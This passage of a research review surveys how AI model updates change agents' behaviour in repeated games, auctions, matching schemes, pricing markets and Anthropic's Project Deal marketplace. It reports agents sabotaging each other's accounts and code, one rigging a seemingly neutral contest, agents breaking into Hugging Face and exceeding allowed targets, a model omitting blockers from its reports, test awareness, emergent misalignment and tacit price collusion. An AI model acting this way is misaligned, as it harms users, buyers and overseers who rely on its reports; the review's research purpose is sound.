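The small models' changes are far too large to be sampling error. The full-size models played only one trial per combination of game and opponent, so each rate has a margin of error of 6 to 10 percentage points. The drop from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro is large enough to be established despite this, but the two Sonnets can't be ranked.

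The full-size models also faced different opponents, because they played only against fixed strategies while the small models also played against each other. In rounds after the first, Opus 4.6 was responding to a cooperative move 72% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, 50% of the time. Haiku's reaction rates imply that it would have cooperated in about 51% of those rounds, instead of 37%, if its opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's did. This estimate overstates the opponents' effect, because a player that cooperates more also gets more cooperation back. Still, some of the 32-point gap between the two models probably comes from the opponents.

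All these results come from a single prompt format without a system prompt. Affonso planned variants with cover stories, goals and personalities but didn't run them at scale. A newer model might simply be quicker to recognise the textbook game behind the neutral labels. *The Memory Curse* (2026) suggests how much the set-up can matter. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated 100% of the time in its prisoner's dilemma, but only 20% of the time in Affonso's games, and 14% after its partner had just cooperated. The two studies differ in their games as well as their prompts, but the 80-point gap is larger than any change between versions in the table.

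An average can also hide a change that matters to a trading partner. Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 have almost the same overall cooperation rate, but in the tenth and last round, when nobody can retaliate, Sonnet 4.5 cooperated 32% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 59%. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at least 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. A marketplace that tested these models only on repeat business would miss how they treat a customer in their last transaction together.

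An update to one agent can also change how other agents behave. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 67% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 18% of the time after a defection. For GPT-5 Mini, the figures are 10.5% and 3%. If each agent reacts only to its partner's last move, at these average rates, two GPT-4o Mini agents end up cooperating 36% of the time. If one of them then switches to GPT-5 Mini, the other's rate falls to 20%, although its own model hasn't changed.

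### Strategies written in advance

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) compared model generations using a method that Willis and colleagues had introduced a year earlier. Each model writes 75 complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma: 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral. A model then turns them into code, and the strategies play matches of 1,000 rounds. Finally, a simulation starts with twelve agents of mixed attitudes and lets those with higher payoffs multiply until only one attitude is left.

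Cooperation won most often in ten of twelve combinations of model and prompt when runs started with equal numbers of each type of agent. The table covers a harder test, in which eight of the twelve agents started out aggressive, and shows the share of runs in which the aggressive agents took over.

| Model | Plain prompt | Game disguised as a real situation | Model revises its own strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
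| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 41% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 32% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 66% | 35% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22% | 46% | 28% |

With the plain prompt, aggression did much worse among the newer models' strategies than among their predecessors'. With other prompts, the newer model sometimes did worse than the older one, though those reversals are small enough to be mostly chance. The older models' figures come from Willis and colleagues, apparently from only 100 runs each, and Zúñiga Bolívar didn't repeat them. The choice of prompt moved Sonnet 4.6's result by 47 points, about twice as much as changing the model generation did with the plain prompt.

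The two studies measure different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the falling cooperation of OpenAI's small models. Affonso measured how models behave without being told how to behave. Zúñiga Bolívar asked models for strategies with each attitude and measured which attitude was most successful. The models also differ, since GPT-5.4 Mini isn't in Affonso's sample. Newer models don't improve outcomes in every setting. Zúñiga Bolívar cites a later study by Willis and colleagues, with hundreds of agents and a different selection process, in which newer models made outcomes worse for the group.

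In the May study, models from the same provider usually wrote the strategies and coded them, so differences between providers could partly reflect coding skill. In August, *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) used GPT-5.4 Mini to code the strategies written by models from four Chinese laboratories. With the plain prompt and equal starting numbers, aggression took over in 1% of runs for Qwen3-Max, 2% for Kimi K2.5, 8% for GLM-5.1 and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The 5% average matches that of the four Western models in May, so a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its behaviour. The study covers only one version from each laboratory, so it can't show a trend over time.

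Such results are sensitive to supporting software. When another model recoded about a tenth of the strategies, the most common winner changed in five of the twelve combinations. All five changes were between cooperative and neutral agents that had been nearly level. The share of aggressive takeovers moved by at most 4 percentage points, so it is safer to track across versions than the most common winner.

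Both authors find that a model's provider predicts its behaviour better than its generation does, though the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Grouping Affonso's 25 cooperation rates by provider accounts for about 40% of their variation, but random groups of the same sizes would account for 25% on average. Zúñiga Bolívar notes that Google's two models sometimes differed more from each other than from other providers' models. A designer would do better to test the exact version, with the prompt it will run on, than to rely on the provider.

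### Agents that share a workplace or a market

Deployed agents have far more options than cooperating or defecting. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested successive Claude models in more open situations. In one experiment, three agents on the same model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and at first didn't know about each other. Agents on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that kept killing each other's processes and planted code disguised as another agent's.

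How these conflicts ended depended heavily on the model version. In 98% of 120 runs with Mythos 5, the agents agreed on a truce. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out, or were still unsettled after four hours. But agents on the more capable models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, sometimes locked their rivals out first and reversed it later. Such a reversal wouldn't be possible in a market where a sale or a payment can't be undone.

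In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a mechanism of their own, a performance contest between the three languages. The agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the other two agents gave up on what their users had asked for. Someone who only counted conflicts would record a success, but the two users whose requests were dropped might disagree.

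Anthropic also had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game together for 12 hours. In groups of 80, agents on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the code but completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of theirs, largely by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and got most of their changes accepted. Judged only by completed changes, Opus 4.8 agents would have seemed to coordinate well when they were avoiding shared work.

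In another experiment, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, with the decisive facts spread among them. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time and groups of other Claude models 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A mechanism meant to pool what participants know, such as a market or a vote, could therefore work well with one model version and fail badly with the version before it.

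Agents on the same model also made nearly identical choices. In one project, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their code branch the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, all the agents settled on one strategy and defected at the same moment, which cut everyone's earnings. When agents had to share a system with limited capacity and couldn't coordinate, they flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

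This uniformity can also lead agents to coordinate instead of compete. In a Bertrand game, sellers of the same product set prices and buyers go to the cheapest, so sellers with equal costs should undercut each other until price is close to cost. Anthropic ran the game with three to eight agents, each told to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. A platform can't rely on blocking messages to prevent coordination if sellers can coordinate through public prices alone.

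Anthropic doesn't compare model versions in the pricing game, so its results don't show whether newer models collude more. All the agents were Claude models, and Anthropic expects agents with different models and backgrounds to behave less uniformly. A high cooperation rate isn't always good, since sellers in this game cooperate at the buyers' expense.

### Later models in OpenAI's own tests

The newest OpenAI model in these game studies is GPT-5.4. OpenAI's alignment tests of later models give some indication of how an update changes an agent that acts for somebody. After its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a hard or impossible task goes beyond the targets it is allowed to touch. Without the safeguards used in production, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI also found GPT-6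 Astra significantly less likely to take harmful actions such as unauthorised transactions.

The next update improved behaviour less consistently. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests it more often failed to mention that something, such as a missing file, had blocked its work. Instructions added to OpenAI's coding agent substantially reduce these omissions, so a firm that runs the model in its own software may need to write similar instructions.

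OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that the new model showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. If that continues, good behaviour in a test game will become weaker evidence of how an agent trades with real money.

### Changes under an unchanged name

A change in a model's habits can look like a loss of ability. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4 had become much worse between March and June at telling whether a number is prime. Critics pointed out that every number in the original test was prime, and that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version "composite", whatever the number. Researchers could make the same mistake with a game that always presents the same dilemma in the same words.

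Like Facchini's audit, *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) suggests that a dated version can change. It measured how strongly GPT-4o's evaluations steered the preferences of agents that adapt to feedback. In May 2026, the effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs. In June, with the same procedure and the same dated model name, it was exactly zero in all eight runs. According to the paper, only a silent update could plausibly explain this. However, a fault in the test software could also produce exact zeros, and this is a single case.

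A deployer can greatly change how some models behave by adjusting how much of the past they see. In the prisoner's dilemma of *The Memory Curse*, when models answered without written reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time with only the last round in its prompt, but 25% of the time with the last 80 rounds. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B cooperated 100% of the time at every memory length tested. A firm that gave all its agents a longer memory could therefore sharply reduce cooperation among agents running one model while seeing no change in the others.

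On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing poor ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI, its automated tests and user trials had looked good. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but none of the tests used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. A purchasing agent with the same fault might accept a seller's claims too readily, and a standard test of its abilities wouldn't reveal the problem.

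Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws, in an experiment that Hadfield and Koh cite. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, while the original model almost never did. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training data said the flawed code was for a security class, so the apparent intent behind the examples mattered as well as their content.

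Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In 2025, other teams produced it by fine-tuning models on bad medical advice and on risky financial advice, including models as small as half a billion parameters. Anthropic researchers found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also became more willing to deceive and sabotage. OpenAI researchers reversed emergent misalignment by fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples. None of this work measured bidding or bargaining, but it suggests that fine-tuning a sales agent on records of underhanded sales tactics is riskier than fine-tuning it on contract formats.

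### Closer to theory, or further apart

Better models may be becoming more like the rational participants that theory describes. The similar results in Affonso's competitive games fit this view. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) fits it too. It compares older models with reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The reasoning models had more similar overall cooperation rates and relied more on the partner's strategy, while the partner's emotions had no overall effect on them. Preliminary evidence suggests they also better distinguish dilemmas that look alike but have different incentives. If this trend continues, updates should become less of a threat to mechanisms in which one strategy is clearly best. Auction experiments can test this directly.

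Rationality is a weaker guide in repeated games. If both players know which round is the last, and each is certain that the other is rational, in theory they defect throughout. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both defect in it. Their moves in the round before can't change that, so they defect in that round too, and so on back to the first. GPT-5 Nano played almost exactly this way. But against a partner that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, constant defection earns only 14 over ten rounds. Cooperating throughout earns 30, and cooperating until the last round, as Gemini 3 Pro often did, earns 32. An agent's best strategy depends on what it believes about its partner, and it can't get that belief from better reasoning alone.

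Rules borrowed from human groups may also fail with AI agents. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) gives the human range of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as 20% to 50%. Every model it tested either cooperated far more than that or didn't cooperate at all. About half of Affonso's models fall within the range, but his rates combine results from several games and many opponents. The benchmark also included a game in which agents contribute to a common fund and can pay to punish each other. Allowing punishment tends to raise contributions among people, but contributions fell furthest among the models that spent the most on it.

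Affonso's coordination games don't distinguish between the two readings. Such games have several equilibria, and the matching rate measures how often two players made the same choice, but not which choice they made. Two versions could each coordinate well with copies of themselves but settle on different options. They would then get similar scores in separate tests and fail to coordinate with each other during a rollout.

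## Controlled experiments: the same auction, matching or pricing game with a different model

Coordination games have several right answers, but a second-price auction has only one, so running it on different models is a direct test of whether a change of model moves agents away from the theory. Wael Albayaydh and Rui Zhao ran this test in August 2026, in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*

### Full efficiency with hardly any truthful bids

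Three agents valued an item at 40, 65 and 90. In each trial, all three ran on the same model, either Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 4 Scout, two open models from Meta. The agent with the value of 90 won all 30 trials on each model, so efficiency was 100% for both. That agent bid 90 in every trial on Llama 4 Scout but only once on Llama 3.1 8B, where its bids ranged from 75 to 100.

Efficiency doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on who wins. Against an agent with a value of 65, bids of 75 and 90 both win, and the winner pays the runner-up's bid either way. The average bid on Llama 3.1 8B doesn't show the difference either. It was only 0.93 below the true value because overbids offset underbids, but individual bids had a standard deviation of 5.43.

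The wide gaps between the values protected the outcome from the agents' errors. If the second agent had valued the item at 85, and both agents' errors had followed a normal distribution with that average and spread, the owner of the agent with the higher value would have lost about a quarter of the auctions it should have won. An operator tracking efficiency would have noticed almost nothing, because each wrong result loses only 5 of a possible 90 in value, which would have kept average efficiency above 98%.

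Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that a strategy-proof rule doesn't by itself make agents truthful, and the gap between 1 and 30 truthful bids is far too large to be chance. Their auction doesn't establish their other claim, that the choice of model matters as much as the mechanism, because it tested only one mechanism and the item went to the right agent with both models. Exact truthfulness is also a strict test, since even a bid of 89 counts as untruthful. The two models differ in size as well as generation, and both are weak by the standards of 2026, so the result is weak evidence of what an update to a leading model would do.

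Llama 4 Scout seemed less truthful in an initial run because the software recorded the first number in each answer instead of the last. A market operator with the same bug could easily have blamed the model. Operators also have the added difficulty of seeing only the bids, whereas the experimenters knew the values behind them.

### What checking messages can and can't do

In these auctions, a checker read every message before delivery and returned any that broke the protocol, such as a bid sent to a rival before the close. It let the untruthful bids through because the protocol allowed a bid of 75 as well as a bid of 90.

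Albayaydh and Zhao also tested the checker in bargaining. Two agents divided 100 units each of goods A and B. One valued A at 2 per unit and B at 1, and the other had the opposite values. The total value is 400 if each takes the good it prefers, but only 300, or 75%, if they split both goods equally. The table gives the average efficiency of completed deals, with the standard deviation in brackets.

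| Model | Free conversation | Fixed message format | Fixed format with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3% (10.2) | 75.8% (15.2) | 78.2% (8.3) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1% (9.3) | 83.5% (6.6) | 82.8% (5.8) |

The fixed format helped Llama 4 Scout find better trades, but Llama 3.1 8B's results stayed close to those of an equal split. Checking made Llama 3.1 8B's results much less variable without clearly raising their average. Albayaydh and Zhao say this reduction in variance replicated in both models, but for Llama 4 Scout it is small enough to be due to chance.

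Every negotiation in the fixed format ended in a deal. In free conversation, 90% did with Llama 3.1 8B and 93% with Llama 4 Scout, though the software had missed agreements in two of the three negotiations it counted as failures for Llama 3.1 8B. In a third task, three agents had to divide five jobs, and they reached agreement in one of 24 attempts. This task can't show whether structure helps, because a bug gave the agents the same instructions in every condition.

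### Bidding errors by auction format

Anand Shah and colleagues compared five models across seven auction settings in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*. The table shows the average distance between actual and theoretical bids, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. The human figures are reconstructed from published experiments. A dash means fewer than 30 usable bids.

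| Format | People | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, private values | 24.8 | 0.1 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 24.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, private values | 5.6 | 0.2 | 8.7 | 3.0 | 9.7 | 54.9 |
| Second-price, linked values | 9.3 | 1.4 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 9.6 | 53.1 |
| Open clock, linked values | 3.5 | – | 0.8 | – | 5.7 | – |
| Closed clock, linked values | 5.8 | – | 0.5 | 1.3 | – | – |
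| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 30.2 | 60.0 | 59.5 | 54.1* | 53.7 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 14.8 | 40.6 | 30.9 | 27.2* | 32.3 |

*29 bids.

With linked values, each bidder's value combines a shared part and a private part. In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but each bidder sees only a noisy estimate of that worth. The bidder with the highest estimate tends to win and overpay, which economists call the winner's curse.

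GPT-5 Mini, the only reasoning model in the group, bid almost exactly right whenever it knew its own value, which supports the idea that better models behave more as theory predicts. But it made large errors in the common-value auctions, where a bidder has to work out what winning would reveal about its estimate. A designer who tested it only with private values would badly overestimate how well it bids on items of uncertain value.

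GPT-5 Mini also failed in the clock auction, which theory recommends for weak reasoners. It announced the best strategy at the start but never completed the sequence of stay-or-quit decisions, so the experiment recorded no bids from it. Better instructions or software might fix this easily, but a marketplace that adopted a clock auction to protect its weaker agents could lose a stronger agent's bids after an update.

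Models also differed in the direction of their errors. When people misbid in second-price auctions, they mostly bid too much. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly bid too little, while Claude 3.5 Haiku bid too much in about two thirds of its errors. Every auction here used copies of one model, so the results don't show the harm that can occur when an overbidding model competes with an underbidding one.

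A second set of auctions gives a rough idea of the size of that harm. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Kehang Zhu, Shah and David Parkes drew bidders' values between $0 and $49. In the sealed-bid second-price auction, bids fell short of value by an average of $0.50 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, $1.60 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, $3.30 for GPT-4o and $5.30 for Gemma 3 27B. At those averages, a Gemma agent would need to value the item almost $5 more than a Claude agent to outbid it. With a clock, the averages ranged only from $0.10 to $1.20 below value. The clock therefore reduced each model's error and brought the models' bids closer together. The second effect matters more for efficiency while a market is part-way through an update.

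Changing the payment rule had little effect on GPT-4o's bids. It bid between 82% and 88% of its value on average in first-price, second-price and third-price auctions. With three bidders, the theoretical bids are two thirds of the value, the full value and twice the value, respectively. The model seems to have bid the same way in all three auctions, and a designer can't correct such an agent by giving it better incentives.

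### A safe description that stops being safe

Zhu and his co-authors also kept the sealed-bid auction fixed and changed the text around it, as a deployer could by editing a system prompt. Averaged over the four models, telling agents that a bid decides whether they win but not what they pay reduced the average error from $3.20 to $1.95. Explaining what happens after a winning bid and after a losing one reduced it to $1.29. Telling agents to think about rivals' bids raised the error from $3.16 to $3.93, and telling them to be risk-averse raised it from $3.20 to $4.71, although the best bid doesn't depend on rivals' bids or on attitudes to risk.

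The agents' written plans would have been a poor guide to these changes. In the first treatment, the bids improved, but none of 600 plans repeated the point about winning and paying.

The newer models GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average error of $0.03 under the standard description. Two of them did much worse when the same rule was described as a "price to win" set by the other bids. Claude Sonnet 5 went from bidding exactly its value to missing it by $8.70 on average, and the error of Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from $0.12 to $2.24. The two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

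In many of its plans, Sonnet 5 correctly derived the equilibrium bid for a first-price auction, which is two thirds of the value with three bidders, but this was the wrong auction format. Values averaged $24.50, so bidding a third too little would give an average error of about $8.20, close to the error observed. The same rewording had no detectable average effect on the four older models. A marketplace that had tested the reworded text on those models would have had good reason to think it safe, but an update to Sonnet 5 could then have made it harmful.

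Some wording helps some models and harms others. Shah and colleagues asked agents to think of a sealed bid as the price at which they would leave a clock auction. This reduced GPT-4o's error from 11.8% to 6.2% and Claude 3.5 Haiku's from 8.1% to 7.1%, but raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 5.0% to 9.3%. They attribute the exception to Gemini already bidding close to its value, which would explain why its error didn't fall, but not why it nearly doubled.

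### Matching without prices

Matching schemes assign people to jobs or children to schools without prices. The main experiment on how language-model agents behave in these schemes is in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026), which gave five applicants and five places known preferences over each other. It tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash under five mechanisms and two forms of free negotiation, with 100 trials in each setting.

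In deferred acceptance, each applicant applies to its first choice, and each place provisionally keeps the best applicant it has seen. Rejected applicants try their next choice until there are no more rejections. If the reports are true, the result is stable, meaning that no applicant and place would both prefer each other to what they got. Ranking places truthfully is also an applicant's best strategy. The Boston mechanism makes each acceptance final at once, which gives applicants a reason to misreport, because an applicant rejected by a popular first choice may find its second choice already full.

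The other three mechanisms put applicants' preferences ahead of stability. Random serial dictatorship lets applicants choose one at a time in a random order. Top trading cycles lets them exchange their priorities at different places. Both are strategy-proof. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance reruns deferred acceptance after cancelling priorities that hurt other applicants without helping their holder. Under this mechanism, applicants can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences.

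Strategy-proof rules mostly came closer to the designer's intent. Under random serial dictatorship, 99% to 100% of reports were truthful, and at least 99% of outcomes were efficient for the applicants in every setting. Deferred acceptance produced a stable outcome at least 86% of the time in every setting, compared with at most 60% when agents negotiated with randomly assigned partners. When applicants chose whom to negotiate with, the results were about as good as under deferred acceptance in a few settings but usually much worse. Under the Boston mechanism, agents often misreported, and often got a better place by doing so.

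Top trading cycles was the exception. Under it, Gemini 2.5 Flash typically reported truthfully only 70% to 90% of the time, less often than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, which isn't strategy-proof. GPT-5.2 was usually more truthful under top trading cycles. So a designer who wanted the rule under which agents are more truthful would choose a different one for each model. In some settings presented as a job market, fewer than half of the outcomes of top trading cycles were efficient.

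Replacing people with agents can also change which rule gets more truthful reports. In two of the markets, taken from an earlier experiment with people, about 55% of people had reported truthfully under deferred acceptance and 70% under the efficiency-adjusted rule. For the language models, the averages were 95% and 87%. Even at 95%, five agents who err independently would all be truthful only 77% of the time. But many misreports don't change who gets which place, just as most of the false bids in the Llama auction would not have changed the winner.

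Hoshino and colleagues kept the preferences and rules the same but had agents act as job seekers, students or parents choosing nurseries. Truth-telling was about 4 percentage points lower on average in the job market, and the drop was clearest with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning off, so a routine change to that setting might alter the result.

The older models in *Engineering Simplicity* also made mistakes under deferred acceptance, ordering 4.2% of pairs of schools wrongly on average. Reminding them that a rejected applicant just moves on to its next choice cut this to 0.2%. Telling them to be risk-averse raised it to about 19%.

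### Collusion that agents have to learn

An agent can also harm a market by playing too well with its rivals. Experiments on this began with Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from trial and error. The program keeps a score Q(s, p) for every price p it could charge in every situation s, such as a pair of prices from the previous period. After charging p and earning a profit π, it updates the score:

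Q(s, p) ← (1 − α)Q(s, p) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, p′)].

Here α is the learning speed, δ is the weight on the future, and s′ is the new situation. The maximum is over the next price p′. The program usually charges the price with the highest score and occasionally tries another.

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and co-authors let pricing programs compete in a simulated market. Without communicating, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival, the rival responded by cutting its own price, and both gradually returned to the high price. Learning this took hundreds of thousands of periods, so many economists doubted it would happen in practice.

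Martino Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz found in 2022 that Q-learning bidders settled on low bids in first-price auctions but not in second-price auctions. In a first-price auction, the best reply to a low bid is only one step higher, so after experimenting with other bids, the bidders can easily drift back to low bids together. In a second-price auction, a winner saves nothing by staying just above its rival. Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won made first-price auctions more competitive, because they could then learn about bids they hadn't tried.

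Q-learners that have learned to collude may stop colluding when an opponent changes. Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn reported in 2022 that collusion consistently broke down when programs played against rivals they hadn't trained with, because each had overfitted its strategy to its training partner. For this kind of agent, updating one seller's program could restore competition.

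### Collusion that comes with the model

Language models don't need such a training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told two pricing agents to maximise long-term profit, without mentioning collusion or saying that the rival was a program. The agents soon charged more than the competitive price.

The researchers compared two prompts that differed in only a few lines. One repeated that long-term profit was the goal, and the other mentioned that a lower price can increase sales. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to profits close to what a monopolist would earn. To find out why, the researchers returned to an earlier point in a run and replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage about avoiding a price war. The agent then set a substantially higher price, so reasoning about avoiding price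 wars was at least part of the cause.

The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the findings hold for GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort, and that language models also earn profits above the competitive level in first-price auctions. A more capable model therefore doesn't necessarily price more competitively, since the high price can be the rational choice if both sellers are patient.

Suppose each seller earns 10 per period at the high price and 6 under competition, and a seller that undercuts earns 13 once before its rival retaliates for good. Keeping the high price pays if

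10/(1 − δ) ≥ 13 + 6δ/(1 − δ),

which requires δ to be at least 3/7, or about 0.43. Both sellers have to meet this condition, so an update that makes one of them less patient can end the arrangement.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how such differences affect prices, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
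|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with less access to market data | 7% |
| One large model (32B), one smaller (14B) | 21% |
| One language model, one Q-learner still learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Prices fell when the agents had different goals or information, but differences in model size had little effect because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it. A regulator therefore can't assume that sellers running on different versions will compete. Keppo and colleagues confirmed their main findings with GPT-5 Mini, which also colluded less when explicitly told not to, so a deployer can reduce the problem through the prompt as long as later edits don't remove the instruction.

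Sellers' profits can also depend heavily on which model they use. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) puts inexpensive models from four providers in the same pricing game, with 20 runs each. On its profit index, where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level, Claude sellers averaged 0.79, Gemini sellers 0.72, DeepSeek sellers 0.24 and GPT sellers −0.15. If every seller in such a market switched from the DeepSeek model to the Gemini one, profits could rise most of the way to the monopoly level without anyone intending it.

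The GPT sellers' average price was higher than a monopolist's, so buyers paid more than they would have under successful collusion, even though the sellers' low score could be mistaken for a sign of competition. The agents' plans included a rule to stay close to rivals' prices but no profit calculation, and prices followed whichever seller had moved last. A regulator who monitored only profits would miss this harm, much as an auctioneer who monitored only efficiency missed the false bids.

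The paper goes too far in calling the tendency to collude a fixed characteristic of the model, because a few lines of prompt moved prices a long way in the experiments of Fish and colleagues. The tendency isn't fixed for a provider either, since GPT-5.2 did sustain high profits in their market.

### What carried over from one model to another

Comparisons between rules carried over from one model to another better than measurements of behaviour did. Clock auctions brought bids closer to values on every model with enough data, first-price rules made the winner's curse worse on all five models, and deferred acceptance was more stable than free negotiation on both models in nearly every setting. These comparisons are useful for choosing a mechanism, but they don't always hold across models. Second-price auctions were easier than first-price ones for the three mid-range models, but harder for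 Llama 3 8B.

Changing the model changed the size and direction of bidding errors, the effect of rewording a rule, the order of the two less familiar matching schemes and the level of prices. A designer who relies on any of these, for instance to set a reserve price from past bids, needs to measure it again after a model update.

The auction and matching experiments filled each market with copies of a single model, so they come close to showing what happens when all agents update at once, but not when only some do.

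## Simulated marketplaces: who gains when agents run on different models

When only some agents update, different models have to trade with each other, and the stronger ones may gain at the others' expense. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured this in trades of real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each received $100 to spend. Claude briefly interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, their prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the office chat system for a week without consulting anybody.

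### Two models in one market

Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know how the markets differed or which one would count. The one that counted was an all-Opus market, where agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then exchanged the goods.

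In the mixed markets, Opus users each closed about two more deals than Haiku users, a large difference given that participants in the real market averaged 5.4 deals. An item was also 7 percentage points more likely to sell if Opus offered it, but this could be chance. A broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

Average prices alone would confuse a model's bargaining skill with the goods it happened to trade. Anthropic therefore compared each item with itself, by fitting this equation to all 782 deals:

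price = item effect + market effect + a × (Opus seller) + b × (Opus buyer) + error.

Each of the last two brackets equals 1 if the description inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The item effect accounts for some items being more expensive than others, as a snowboard is than a paperback, and the market effect accounts for anything that moved all prices in one copy of the market. The coefficients a and b then measure how the price of the same item changed with the model on each side. The comparison relies on the 161 items that sold in at least two of the markets. The models don't vary in the all-Opus markets, but those markets help establish each item's usual price.

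Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, each about an eighth of the average price of $20.05. In the raw averages, Opus sellers got $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap more than twice the $2.45 estimate. Either those pairs traded different goods, or Opus sellers did especially well against Haiku buyers, which the equation behind the estimates doesn't allow for.

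Adding the two estimates gives the predicted price of an item relative to a deal between two Haiku agents.

| | Haiku buyer | Opus buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku seller | 0 | −$2.45 |
| Opus seller | +$2.68 | +$0.23 |

Switching to Opus gets a user a better price whatever model the other side uses, but if both sides switch, the price hardly moves. The price advantage is therefore a transfer from one user to another, and there is no reason to expect a general upgrade to make everyone $2.50 better off per deal. The extra deals may also be partly a transfer, because Opus agents could have taken some that Haiku agents would otherwise have made.

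The experiment randomly assigned models to participants, but it did not randomize which deals took place. Anthropic notes that if Opus agents found better opportunities, the price estimates may overstate the model's effect. The participants were volunteers from one AI company, trading with colleagues in a market that wasn't especially competitive. The experiment also compares a large model with a small one, so it is only indirect evidence about what happens when an old version trades with a new one.

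### Losing without noticing

Participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction was about 0.2 points higher with Opus, a difference that could be due to chance.

Anthropic also asked people to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. This sample is too small to establish that people are indifferent. If 65% of people preferred the Opus result, a test on 28 of them would detect that preference only about 30% of the time.

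Still, these participants could compare all four results, whereas the owner of a real agent sees only one. If an update weakens some agents, a marketplace that relies on complaints may therefore wait a long time for them. Owners who do notice may also accept the weaker performance. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in a chapter on AI agents in digital markets, describe users as trading off the quality of decisions against the effort an agent saves them.

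### Instructions and information

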